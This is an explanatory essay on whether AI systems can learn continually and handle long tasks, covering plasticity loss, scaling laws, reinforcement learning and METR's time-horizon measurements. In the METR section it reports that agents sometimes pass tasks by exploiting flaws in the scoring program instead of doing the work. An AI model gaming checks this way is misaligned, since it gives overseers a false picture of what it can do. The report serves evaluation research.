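T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training, and P is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger can train on about 6.7 times as many tokens before it declines. The formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion parameters, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. Both figures fit earlier research, which found signs of trouble in 1-billion-parameter models trained on more than 2 trillion tokens but no consistent signs in 7-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion.

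Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues concluded that scale delays the loss of learning ability but cannot prevent it. They also found this loss in three small models that trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of language can't fully explain it. But the effect was much milder than in the ImageNet experiment. The 27-million-parameter model trained on the language sequence for 320 billion tokens before it learned Vietnamese worse than it had after the first round.

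Extending the formula to a model with a trillion parameters gives a decline after roughly 540 trillion tokens, about 36 times the 15 trillion used to train Meta's open model Llama 3 70B. This is only a rough guide, because a trillion parameters is more than 3,000 times the size of the largest model tested. If the estimate is roughly right, the largest models could learn for a long time before the decline became serious, and forgetting would be the more urgent problem.

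The two problems also interact, because the crudest way to restore plasticity is to reset the weights, which also erases what the network has learned. *FIRE* (2026) tried this when continuing the pretraining of a language model on new data, and found that the loss of earlier knowledge outweighed the benefit of restored plasticity.

### Learning the next task from fewer examples

A network that never forgot could still need as many examples for its hundredth task as for its first. A standard result in learning theory shows how much prior knowledge could save. Suppose a learner chooses among a finite set H of possible rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that fits every example so far. The learner wants to be at least 1 − δ sure that its chosen rule is wrong in no more than a fraction ε of new cases. It is enough to see m examples, where

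m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

and |H| is the number of rules. To see why, consider a rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. It fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, and m examples in a row with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

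Russell's example of predicting traffic on the Bay Bridge illustrates this. Suppose the learner has 100 yes-or-no facts about each day, such as whether it is raining or there is a baseball game. The rule is that traffic is heavy whenever all the facts in a certain group are true. Each fact is either in the group or not, so there are 2^100 possible rules. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs (69.3 + 3.0) / 0.1, or about 723 days of examples. If it already knows that only ten of the facts can matter, 2^10 rules remain, and it needs (6.9 + 3.0) / 0.1, or about 99 days.

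The bound guarantees that this many examples are enough, but a learner may need fewer. The prior knowledge also has to be correct. If the true rule includes an eleventh fact, none of the remaining 1,024 rules is right, and more examples won't help.

For large networks, the formula gives numbers far too high to be useful. A network with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each has up to 2^(1.12 trillion) possible settings, for which the formula gives a bound of almost 8 trillion examples. In practice, such a network can learn a new task from far fewer because its earlier training has given it useful representations. The formula explains why prior knowledge matters but doesn't predict how much data a network needs.

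Neural networks do use earlier learning, but how much it helps depends heavily on how they take in new material. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that models in training learn from examples a millionth as efficiently as people do, a rough figure that he doesn't derive in the essay. But a model can often pick up a new format or rule from a handful of examples in its context window.

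Patel sees a dilemma because in-context learning needs little data but a lot of memory, while training the weights needs little extra memory but a lot of data. As an example of weight updates that work, he cites the code-completion model in Cursor, a programming tool. The model handles over 400 million requests a day and uses all of them to learn one thing, which suggested edits programmers accept. One employee produces far less data in six months at one company.

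### A world too big for any fixed model

Some researchers argue that no amount of training before release can be enough. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, attribute this idea, the big world hypothesis, to Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton. Its premise is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. Sutton considers this obvious because the world contains many other agents (*Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital podcast interview, 2026). Any agent's model of the world must therefore be a rough approximation. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is dealing with, so the agent has to keep adjusting its model as that changes.

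Suppose the one-weight network faces a world that alternates between task A and task B, staying with each for 100 steps. A fixed weight does best at 2, with an error of 1 at every step. A weight that moves halfway to the current best value at each step has an error of 4 just after a switch, then 1, then 0.25 and so on, for an average of about 0.05 over the 100 steps. Overwriting the old task is better here because the network is too small to hold both. But if the task changed at every step, the moving weight's average error would settle at about 1.8, worse than the fixed weight's 1. The case for continual learning therefore depends on how long each situation lasts compared with the time needed to adapt to it.

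Lewandowski and colleagues made the hypothesis precise by treating the agent as a small program running inside a much larger computation, the environment, so the agent is always smaller than its world, however much it grows. They proposed a goal called interactivity, which measures how well an agent keeps producing new behaviour that it can still learn to predict, and showed that an agent pursuing this goal does worse if it stops learning. In their experiments, they scored each agent by how much better it predicted than a copy that had stopped learning, and ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity. This is weak evidence about performance on useful work, because the goal rewards continued learning by design.

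The hypothesis is plausible even without the formal version. Companies change their software and staff, and no training set contains next year's decisions. This supports the idea that something in the system must keep changing, but it doesn't show that the weights must change, because a language model with frozen weights still has a context window whose contents change. Javed accepted in the interview that context can hold some of what an agent learns, but maintained that the weights must also change. His example was people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk by watching their feet.

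### Six months of work in a context window

An agent could learn a job without any change to its weights if its context window were large enough and the model could make good use of everything in it. It would also avoid catastrophic forgetting, since new text doesn't overwrite old text. *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling* formalizes this idea by treating everything a learner meets as one long sequence. It trains a model on many such sequences so that the model becomes good at learning from what came earlier in the current one.

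*Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) offers some small-scale support. On a simple, slowly changing number-prediction task, a plain network soon lost its plasticity and never recovered, while a stripped-down transformer with access to stored examples kept its plasticity.

Patel estimates that many employees need six months to become useful, and asks whether a context window could simply hold those six months. Six months is roughly 125 working days of eight hours, or 1,000 hours. If an employee reads, hears or writes 150 words a minute throughout, and English averages 1.3 tokens per word, that comes to about 12,000 tokens an hour, or 12 million in total. Patel puts video at around 1 million tokens per hour, so work that depends on seeing things would take about 1 billion. An agent that instead wrote 500 words of notes a day would have about 81,000 tokens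 after six months.

A running model stores a set of numbers for every token in its context window so that it can attend to that token later. Patel puts this at 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B. The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

| What the agent keeps from six months | Tokens | Working memory | Compared with the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily notes | 81,000 | 26 gigabytes | about a fifth |
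| All text and speech | 12 million | 3.8 terabytes | 27 times |
| Continuous video | 1 billion | 320 terabytes | about 2,300 times |

Transformer's article puts the longest context windows at 1 to 2 million tokens. One worker's notes from one job would easily fit in a window that size, but all the text and speech would fill at least six of the largest windows, and video would fill at least 500. A few years of engineering could plausibly close the gap for text and speech, especially since newer designs need less memory per token. Memory is therefore a serious objection for a robot or a surgeon's assistant, but a much weaker one for an accountant. A company that ran 1,000 such agents, each with its own history, would need 1,000 times the memory, whereas all of them could share one set of weights.

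The record takes a lot of memory only while the model has all of it in view at once. Stored as text on a disk, 12 million tokens take up around 50 megabytes, less than a short video. A harness can keep the whole record and load only the relevant parts, if it can identify them. This is Russell's requirement that a learner should know which of its knowledge bears on a new question. Searching for a customer's name is easy, but it is harder to notice that a shipping delay in March resembles a staffing problem in August when the two entries have no words in common.

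A model may not use material well even when it fits in the context window. Patel quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that performance may degrade when developers train a model on short contexts and then run it on long ones. More training on long contexts might address that cause, but a window's advertised size still overstates what a model can learn from its contents.

### Does the learning have to be compressed?

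Patel also argues that the weights are a better place for learning than working memory because they store far less per token. Llama 3 70B has 16 bits for each of its 70 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 0.075 bits per training token. Its working memory uses about 35 million times as much for each token in context. With so little room in the weights, training can't record everything word for word and has to extract patterns that apply to many cases. Patel believes people learn in a similar way, and points to people with exceptional recall for tables of numbers who struggle with abstractions and metaphors.

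This is an argument by analogy, and he reports no experiment that tests it. The 35-million-fold difference also overstates the gap in stored information, because working memory uses a bulky format for quick access and most of its space does not hold new information. A small store does not guarantee that a network will learn useful patterns, since it can also use its limited space to memorise.

Notes are also compressed. For example, an agent that writes "this supplier delivers a week late in winter" has turned dozens of emails into one general rule. In the traffic example, a one-line note naming the ten facts that matter would cut the number of days needed from 723 to 99, whether the note was in the weights or the context window. A model that had never heard of doubles in backgammon could define the term in its notes and use it from then on.

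Some knowledge is hard to put into words. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel imagines a series of beginners who each play the saxophone once, write notes for the next beginner and leave. No number of notes would make the next beginner a good player. The comparison is strongest for physical skills and for judgement that experts can't explain. It is weaker for a language model doing office work, because the model is already fluent in written language, which the notes use, while the beginners have never touched a saxophone.

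In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton objected that a language model forms its concepts through changes to its weights during training, and he sees no reason for that process to happen only once. He called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" by giving each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and regularly introducing new units, as in continual backpropagation. But he and Javed still hope to do this over the next couple of years at Oak Lab, the company they founded for this purpose. Javed added that developers could not apply the method to an existing model and would have to train a new one from the start.

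One proposed way to move learning from context into weights clarifies the disagreement. After a long session, a developer could train the model to make the same predictions without the session in its context window as it makes with it. Any insight the weights gain this way must already have existed in the context window, so compression didn't produce it. The benefit is that the model starts the next session with the insight and an empty window.

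Retaining earlier lessons matters more when each lesson depends on the ones before it, as in arithmetic. A fixed context window can hold only so many lessons before older ones have to be shortened or removed. A network can also store lessons in its weights. The number of weights doesn't grow as lessons accumulate, but each round of training on new lessons may damage the old ones.

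## The argument that more training will supply both abilities

The companies that build the largest models are betting that neither problem needs a special solution. They expect a model to learn to divide up long projects, catch its own mistakes and use what it has found out because training rewards these skills, much as earlier models learned grammar.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) set out both camps' arguments in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. Optimists point out that performance has improved predictably with size over several orders of magnitude, and that nobody has a principled reason to expect the trend to fail at any particular scale. They expect artificial data to make up for a shortage of human text,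 and tools and step-by-step reasoning to cover other weaknesses. Sceptics reply that current systems lack world models and causal reasoning, and that making them larger won't provide either.

### What scaling laws predict

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, its average penalty for predicting the next token, falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computation. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the result in 2022 with this formula:

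L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Multiplying both the parameters and the tokens by ten takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the loss to about 1.81. This raises the probability the model typically gives to the correct token from 14% to 16%, and the most it could reach is 18%.

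This was useful to companies, which could train a few small models and forecast the loss of a large one before paying to train it. But the loss is an average over every kind of text, and nothing in the formula represents planning or learning. Sarma and colleagues call the relationship between loss and general intelligence unclear. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) add that simple scaling laws sometimes break down, although they have predicted a lot over limited ranges.

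An ability can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, because a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly raise the chance of finishing a long task. Sarma and colleagues describe research in which apparent jumps in ability disappeared when researchers measured the probability of a correct answer instead of counting passes and failures. Current failures on long tasks are therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit.

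Training methods have become more efficient as the amount of computation has grown. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of training methods threefold. Multiplied together, these give about 11-fold growth a year, which they round down to ten. They attribute the efficiency gains mostly to many small changes and less to breakthroughs. This only partly supports the optimists, because researchers measure efficiency by the computation needed to reach a level of performance that some model has already reached. The figure therefore doesn't show whether an ability that no model has yet would need a larger idea.

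Data may also run short. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that between 2026 and 2032 language models will have used up the high-quality public text written by people. In the example above, unlimited parameters with the same 1.4 trillion tokens would lower the loss only to 1.85. Developers therefore now have models practise on tasks, which produces new data.

Both camps expect test scores to keep rising, so higher scores alone won't settle the argument. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle unfamiliar problems with many steps. Transformer's article on scaling reports little hard evidence that the approach will stop working soon.

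### The Bitter Lesson

Optimists often appeal to "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computation had beaten methods that relied on built-in human knowledge. In chess, for example, researchers had tried to program human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. He saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

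*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative blog post, offers a statistical explanation. More data and computation average out random noise in learning, but they don't correct a wrong assumption built into the method. A simplification that helps a small system can therefore hold back a large one. If this is right, building a fixed hierarchy of actions into an agent might help it at first and limit it later.

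Sutton himself considers language models incomplete, and the lesson doesn't imply that they are enough. According to a summary of *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel's essay about their conversation, Sutton objects that the models learn nothing from the computation used when people run them. He also objects that their training depends on human data, which doesn't grow with computing power, and that they learn what a person would say next, but an agent needs to know what will happen if it acts. By Sutton's standard, a method that depends on a limited amount of human text makes poor use of more computation.

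Patel replies that learning by imitation and learning by trial and error lie on a continuum. He compares the pretrained model to fossil fuels, a necessary intermediate stage, and thinks the gaps Sutton has found are real but don't doom the approach. Reinforcement learning partly answers the complaint about data, because the model generates its own experience. But developers still freeze the weights when training ends, so the complaint that models don't learn during use remains.

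The Bitter Lesson is also compatible with the weak reading of Russell's claim. Search and learning may beat built-in knowledge, but people still had to invent the forms of search and learning that worked.

### Practising on tasks a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is now the main method for teaching models to carry out tasks. In one common version, group relative policy optimisation, training on a programming task goes like this:

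1. A developer takes a software project with a missing feature and supplies tests that pass only if the feature works.
2. The model attempts the task several times, say eight, each time from an identical copy of the project. The attempts differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random.
3. A program runs the tests and scores each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary.
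5. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass then counts for +1.73 and each failure for −0.58. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the group.

If attempts that start with a plan succeed more often, training makes planning more common. Nobody has to show the model how to divide up the task or when to check its work.

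In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel writes that AI companies hope training on millions of checkable tasks, across thousands of varied environments, will produce general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended job for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Optimists expect other weaknesses to disappear too, just as larger models solved problems in language processing that were once thought fundamental.

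Such training could also teach a model to learn within a session. An agent working on unfamiliar software has to find out how the software behaves, and attempts in which it learns faster tend to score higher. Across thousands of different environments, a general habit of investigating becomes more useful relative to memorised facts. A model that learned quickly from its context window would come close to general-purpose AI in Russell's sense, even if its training had been very inefficient. The company could afford that inefficiency because it pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

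If an agent starts each training task from scratch and is scored only on that task, nothing rewards it for keeping a lesson that would help with the next one. Developers could fix this by lengthening the same kind of training, so that each attempt covers a series of related tasks and the later tasks count toward the score.

### Work that nobody can repeat a thousand times

Patel's main objection is that training needs both a checkable result and many attempts from the same starting point, so that the developer can see which differences in the agent's behaviour led to success. Software suits this well, because a thousand copies of the model can each work on an identical copy of a project.

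His example of the problem is computer use, in which an agent operates websites and applications as a person would. It's easy to check whether the agent ordered the right item, yet he thought progress had been much slower than in coding. He mentions other causes, such as a shortage of good visual training data, but thinks people underrate how hard it is to repeat a task many times. Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build copies of popular websites and applications, but this took a lot of labour when he wrote.

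Building a business or winning an election is much harder to repeat. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with one speech changed.

Better simulators are part of the answer. Patel expects models that are good at coding to build accurate copies of applications themselves, which would solve much of the problem for computer use. Self-driving cars also show how much practice can achieve. According to Transformer, Waymo's system has driven over 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, while a learner in Florida needs 50 supervised hours. Developers can't provide similar practice for elections unless they can simulate voters accurately, which is itself a difficult research problem.

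The companies mainly reply that a general skill wouldn't need practice in every domain. First-time founders, for example, rely on what they learned elsewhere. Patel accepts that this is an open empirical question. He asks whether a heavily trained model could have improved on Lyndon Johnson's own judgement about how to win his 1948 Senate race, or built SpaceX starting with $100 million in 2002. His evidence for doubt is thin. It is mainly a remark by Amodei about models trained on short contexts and run on long ones, and Patel admits he may be reading too much into it.

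He has a better argument in *bits per sample*, where he asks why models that excel in coding competitions also leave foreseeable bugs throughout a project. A test gives the same score to an attempt that used a careful general method as to one that matched the problem to a familiar trick. If the trick comes up more often, training reinforces it and the general method becomes rarer. The 2026 blog post suggests a reply. It argues that reinforcement learning produces narrow skills when developers train on narrow tasks, and that pretraining only seems to generalise further because predicting text involves a huge variety of tasks. This suggests training on more varied tasks, but the post offers no experiment showing that variety would be enough.

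### How much a pass or a failure can teach

Another objection is that one result carries very little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and H(p) can't be higher than that. The last column below gives the chance that a group of eight attempts contains no success, which Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, calculate as (1 − p)^8.

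| Chance of success | Information per attempt | Groups of eight that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 bits | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 bits | 99% |

A success with a 1 in 100 chance carries 6.6 bits of information, but each of the 99 failures carries only about 0.014 bits. In pretraining, the model is shown the right answer every time, so a correct token to which it assigned a 1 in 100 chance always provides 6.6 bits.

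Longer tasks make the comparison worse, because each attempt uses more tokens while its score carries no more information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses the example of o3, an OpenAI model that completed half of the tasks that take people about 1.5 hours. The paper gives 1 million output tokens as a reasonable guess for the length of each attempt. On a pass-or-fail task of this length, training would yield less than one bit of information per million tokens.

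The blog post replies that these few bits concern exactly what the developer wants. Most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with finishing a task. The post says that reinforcement learning often produces large gains within a few hundred or thousand training steps, sometimes within ten. It also claims training the model to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token, works less well, even though this supplies far more information. The post gives no data for these observations. If they're right, counting bits is a poor way to predict how much a model will improve.

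Even so, by the post's own account, the model must succeed reasonably often from the start. Developers therefore often train the model on examples of agents at work before it practises by itself. The need for early success is a serious limitation for the kind of discovery Russell wanted. If a task depends on an unfamiliar larger action that the model almost never tries, scoring only the final result gives it almost nothing to learn from.

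The one-bit limit applies only when the developer gives a single pass-or-fail score. Ten checkpoints can provide up to ten bits, and a grader who marks the work from 0 to 100 can provide up to 6.7 bits. The researcher Susan Zhang points out in a post collected in *sft v rl* (2025) that with rewards along the way, the information can grow with the length of the attempt.

However, accurate scores for unfinished work are expensive. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, finds that scoring each step helps, but that labeling the steps of every task costs too much. A second model can grade the steps more cheaply, but training then also rewards any bad steps that model mistakenly scores highly.

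Hu and colleagues found a way around the cost for some kinds of work. Their program first creates a complete, correct solution, such as a clean database for a shop, and then damages the files in known ways. The agent has to repair them. Because the program knows the correct state at every stage, it can score the agent's progress after each turn. An attempt's reward is

R = (1 if the attempt passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × progress

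where progress runs from 0 to 1. A stage earns no more credit than the least complete stage it depends on, so the agent can't gain much by skipping ahead. A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so finishing always pays better.

In one group of eight attempts, the usual method would have scored them all zero. Five filled the context window, two submitted an incomplete database, and one finished the database but never submitted it. Their progress scores differed, so the model could still learn from the group.

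The researchers trained an open model with 27 billion parameters on 1,170 tasks they had made. On the computing and mathematics part of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, the share of tasks the model solved at least once in five attempts rose by 65%, to 28%. That matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The model's average success rate per attempt also rose by 150% on part of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, although the researchers hadn't designed the training tasks for that benchmark.

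These are large gains from a fairly small set of tasks, and they carried over to a different test. But another company's model took only about 12 minutes on a typical attempt at a training task. The method also needs the correct answer at every stage, which nobody has for a new business or an unsolved scientific problem.

### Does practice on short tasks carry over to long ones?

The bet on general skill depends heavily on whether training on short tasks can teach a model to handle long ones, because short tasks take much less work to make and check. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, tested this with school mathematics problems. They joined the problems into chains, so that the answer to one supplied a number in the next, and scored only the final answer.

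Their model, with 3 billion parameters, solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 0.828², or about 69%, of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35%. The researchers concluded that chains require an additional skill, such as keeping track of intermediate results. They express the chance of solving a two-problem chain as p² × σ, where p is the success rate on single problems and σ is the reliability of that extra skill. The results imply a σ of about 0.51.

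Ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems raised σ only to about 0.57. Training on chains that gradually grew from two problems to five raised it to about 0.79. The table shows the share of chains each model solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 5 problems | 8 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 82.8% | 35.1% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Single problems | 83.2% | 39.4% | 2.1% | 0% |
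| Chains of growing length | 86.0% | 58.5% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

Training on five-problem chains from the start didn't make the model better at them, because it succeeded too rarely to learn. In a simplified mathematical model, Motwani and colleagues proved that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with task length if training starts at full length, but only polynomially if it lengthens tasks in stages. Rewarding every step reduces the number of attempts by a similar amount.

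The staged training also raised the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. Even with these improvements, the model failed more than 90% of five-problem chains.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a different kind of task. Models learned to insert and delete items in lists and other data structures. Training on single operations didn't reliably help with sequences of operations, while training on sequences helped with both. The gap was widest when the model had to combine the results of separate branches of work, which long projects often require. In those cases, even models trained on whole tasks got much worse as the problems grew.

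He and colleagues found that reinforcement learning carried over to longer problems better than training on worked examples. This may partly explain the weaker transfer in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), which trained models on worked examples. A model with 1.7 billion parameters learned four-step workflows perfectly, but completed only 5 of 20 eight-step workflows and none of the 20 with sixteen steps. An 8-billion-parameter model that trained on sixteen-step workflows completed all 20.

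All of these models are tiny by current standards. Larger ones start with more varied knowledge and may be better at applying what they learn on short tasks to long ones, so the experiments don't prove the companies wrong. But the results make it unwise to assume that a model good at short tasks will be good at long ones without training on them.

Practice on longer tasks has a much better record. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a small model had to look as many as 256 steps ahead without writing out its reasoning. It reached 98% accuracy when the researchers increased the distance in stages, and about 45% when they trained it at the full distance from the start. In *KLong* (2026), Liu, Ma and colleagues train an agent on pieces of long recorded attempts by a stronger model, then let it practise under time limits that grow in stages.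 *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports gains on all 12 of its benchmarks after training on artificial records of long jobs. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) claims that an agent with 35 billion parameters matched the performance of trillion-parameter models after training on long tasks.

Training on longer tasks counts as scaling under the rule for separating new ideas from more of the same, so these results favour the optimists on the first of Russell's two abilities. Suppose training on tasks of each length let a model succeed often enough at tasks twice as long to start learning from them. Ten doublings would then take it from one-hour tasks to 1,024-hour tasks, about six months of one person's work. Every stage would still need tasks that the developer can check and repeat. A software agent may finish six months of human work in a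 few days, but an agent that practises running election campaigns can't learn whether it won until the election is held.

The experiments provide much less evidence about the cumulative use of knowledge. A chain of problems tests whether a model can carry a number from one step to the next. None of these studies tested whether a model that had finished one project could finish the next faster or with fewer mistakes.

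## Experiments that measure how long a task AI can finish

Much of the evidence on how long a task the largest models can finish comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. In March 2025, METR proposed measuring a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a chosen success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours, although the model may finish them in ten minutes.

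### How METR measures a time horizon

*Against the METR graph*, a critical article by Nathan Witkin in Transformer, describes the original suite of 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, 97 are software tasks that take roughly a minute to 30 hours, and seven are AI research projects that take at least eight hours.

METR first needed to know how long people take, so for the 97 software tasks it used 286 successful attempts by engineers, about three per task. It found most of these engineers through its employees' professional contacts and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

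The model then attempts the tasks as an agent, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

P(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes people t minutes. H is the 50% horizon, the task length at which P is one half. β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^β. H and β are fitted by finding the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. The 80% horizon is H × (1/4)^(1/β).

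If H is 120 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds on two-thirds of one-hour tasks and one-third of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

METR fits one curve to tasks of every length, so a few results can change the estimated horizon a lot. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. It succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, because it failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range and this lowered the whole curve. That range had only six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests. The article suggests that the subject caused the failures more than the length did, because AI companies were wary of teaching their models to hack.

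### From one hour to at least sixteen

In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached a task length of about three hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes in November (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours that spring.

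Twelve hours is about 12 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, which implies that the horizon doubled every 3.3 months over the year. METR originally estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In mid-January, Cotra forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

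However, the estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time over that year would be 4.9 months with the lower figure and 2.0 months with the higher one. Both are shorter than seven months, but the calculation uses only two models and ignores the uncertainty about the earlier one. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

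The intervals became so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models fail. To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records a switch to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. On introducing it in January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and the new figures mostly lay within the old confidence intervals. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated.

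Cheating made the measurements even less certain. An agent can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, and METR has to decide how to count such attempts. The 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or over 270, depending on how METR counted them. If the model's curve were as steep as Opus 4.5's, this difference would correspond to raising the success rate on 11-hour tasks from 50% to about 87%. The 270-hour figure also depends on extending the curve far beyond the original suite's longest software tasks, to lengths where METR had no results.

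METR published a new task suite on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. The trend is still exponential, with a reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase per year.

The update also tested judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results appear in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

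According to the summary, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These statements conflict only if the bar stood for usefulness, since a design could be competent enough to pass and still not help METR learn what it wanted to know. On either reading, models improved during the year, but if the first statement is right, they had not yet produced a design that METR's staff could use.

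Designing an evaluation involves deciding what is worth measuring. This is closer to the judgement Russell wanted from a planner than finishing a specified program is, so the contrast with the software tasks supports him to some extent. But that contrast is based on a few tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

### Is failure equally likely at every moment?

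A simple theory would explain why agents fail more often on long tasks. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal error in every minute's worth of human work. This is the compounding-error formula with minutes in place of steps, and it gives

P(t) = 2^(−t/H)

The chance of success halves with every additional H minutes of task length, where H is the model's 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the length t at which 2^(−t/H) equals 0.8, so it should be 0.32 × H for any model.

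Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, from which the theory predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR estimated 27 minutes. The 50% horizon and METR's 80% estimate give a β of about 0.58, which makes it possible to compare the whole curves.

| Time a person needs | Success if failure is equally likely at every moment | Success on METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 98% | 89% |
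| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 3% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks than the theory predicts. Its curve is also higher than predicted on long tasks, but this is weaker evidence, because METR had few long tasks and the logistic formula itself makes success fall slowly on very long tasks.

A likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose the model can't do 16% of tasks at all, whatever their length, and that on the rest it has a constant chance of failing in each minute of task length, so that its chance of success halves every 386 minutes. Its 50% horizon would be 289 minutes and its 80% horizon 27 minutes, matching METR's estimates. The tasks it can't do might involve a file format it handles badly or a kind of visual detail it can't make out.

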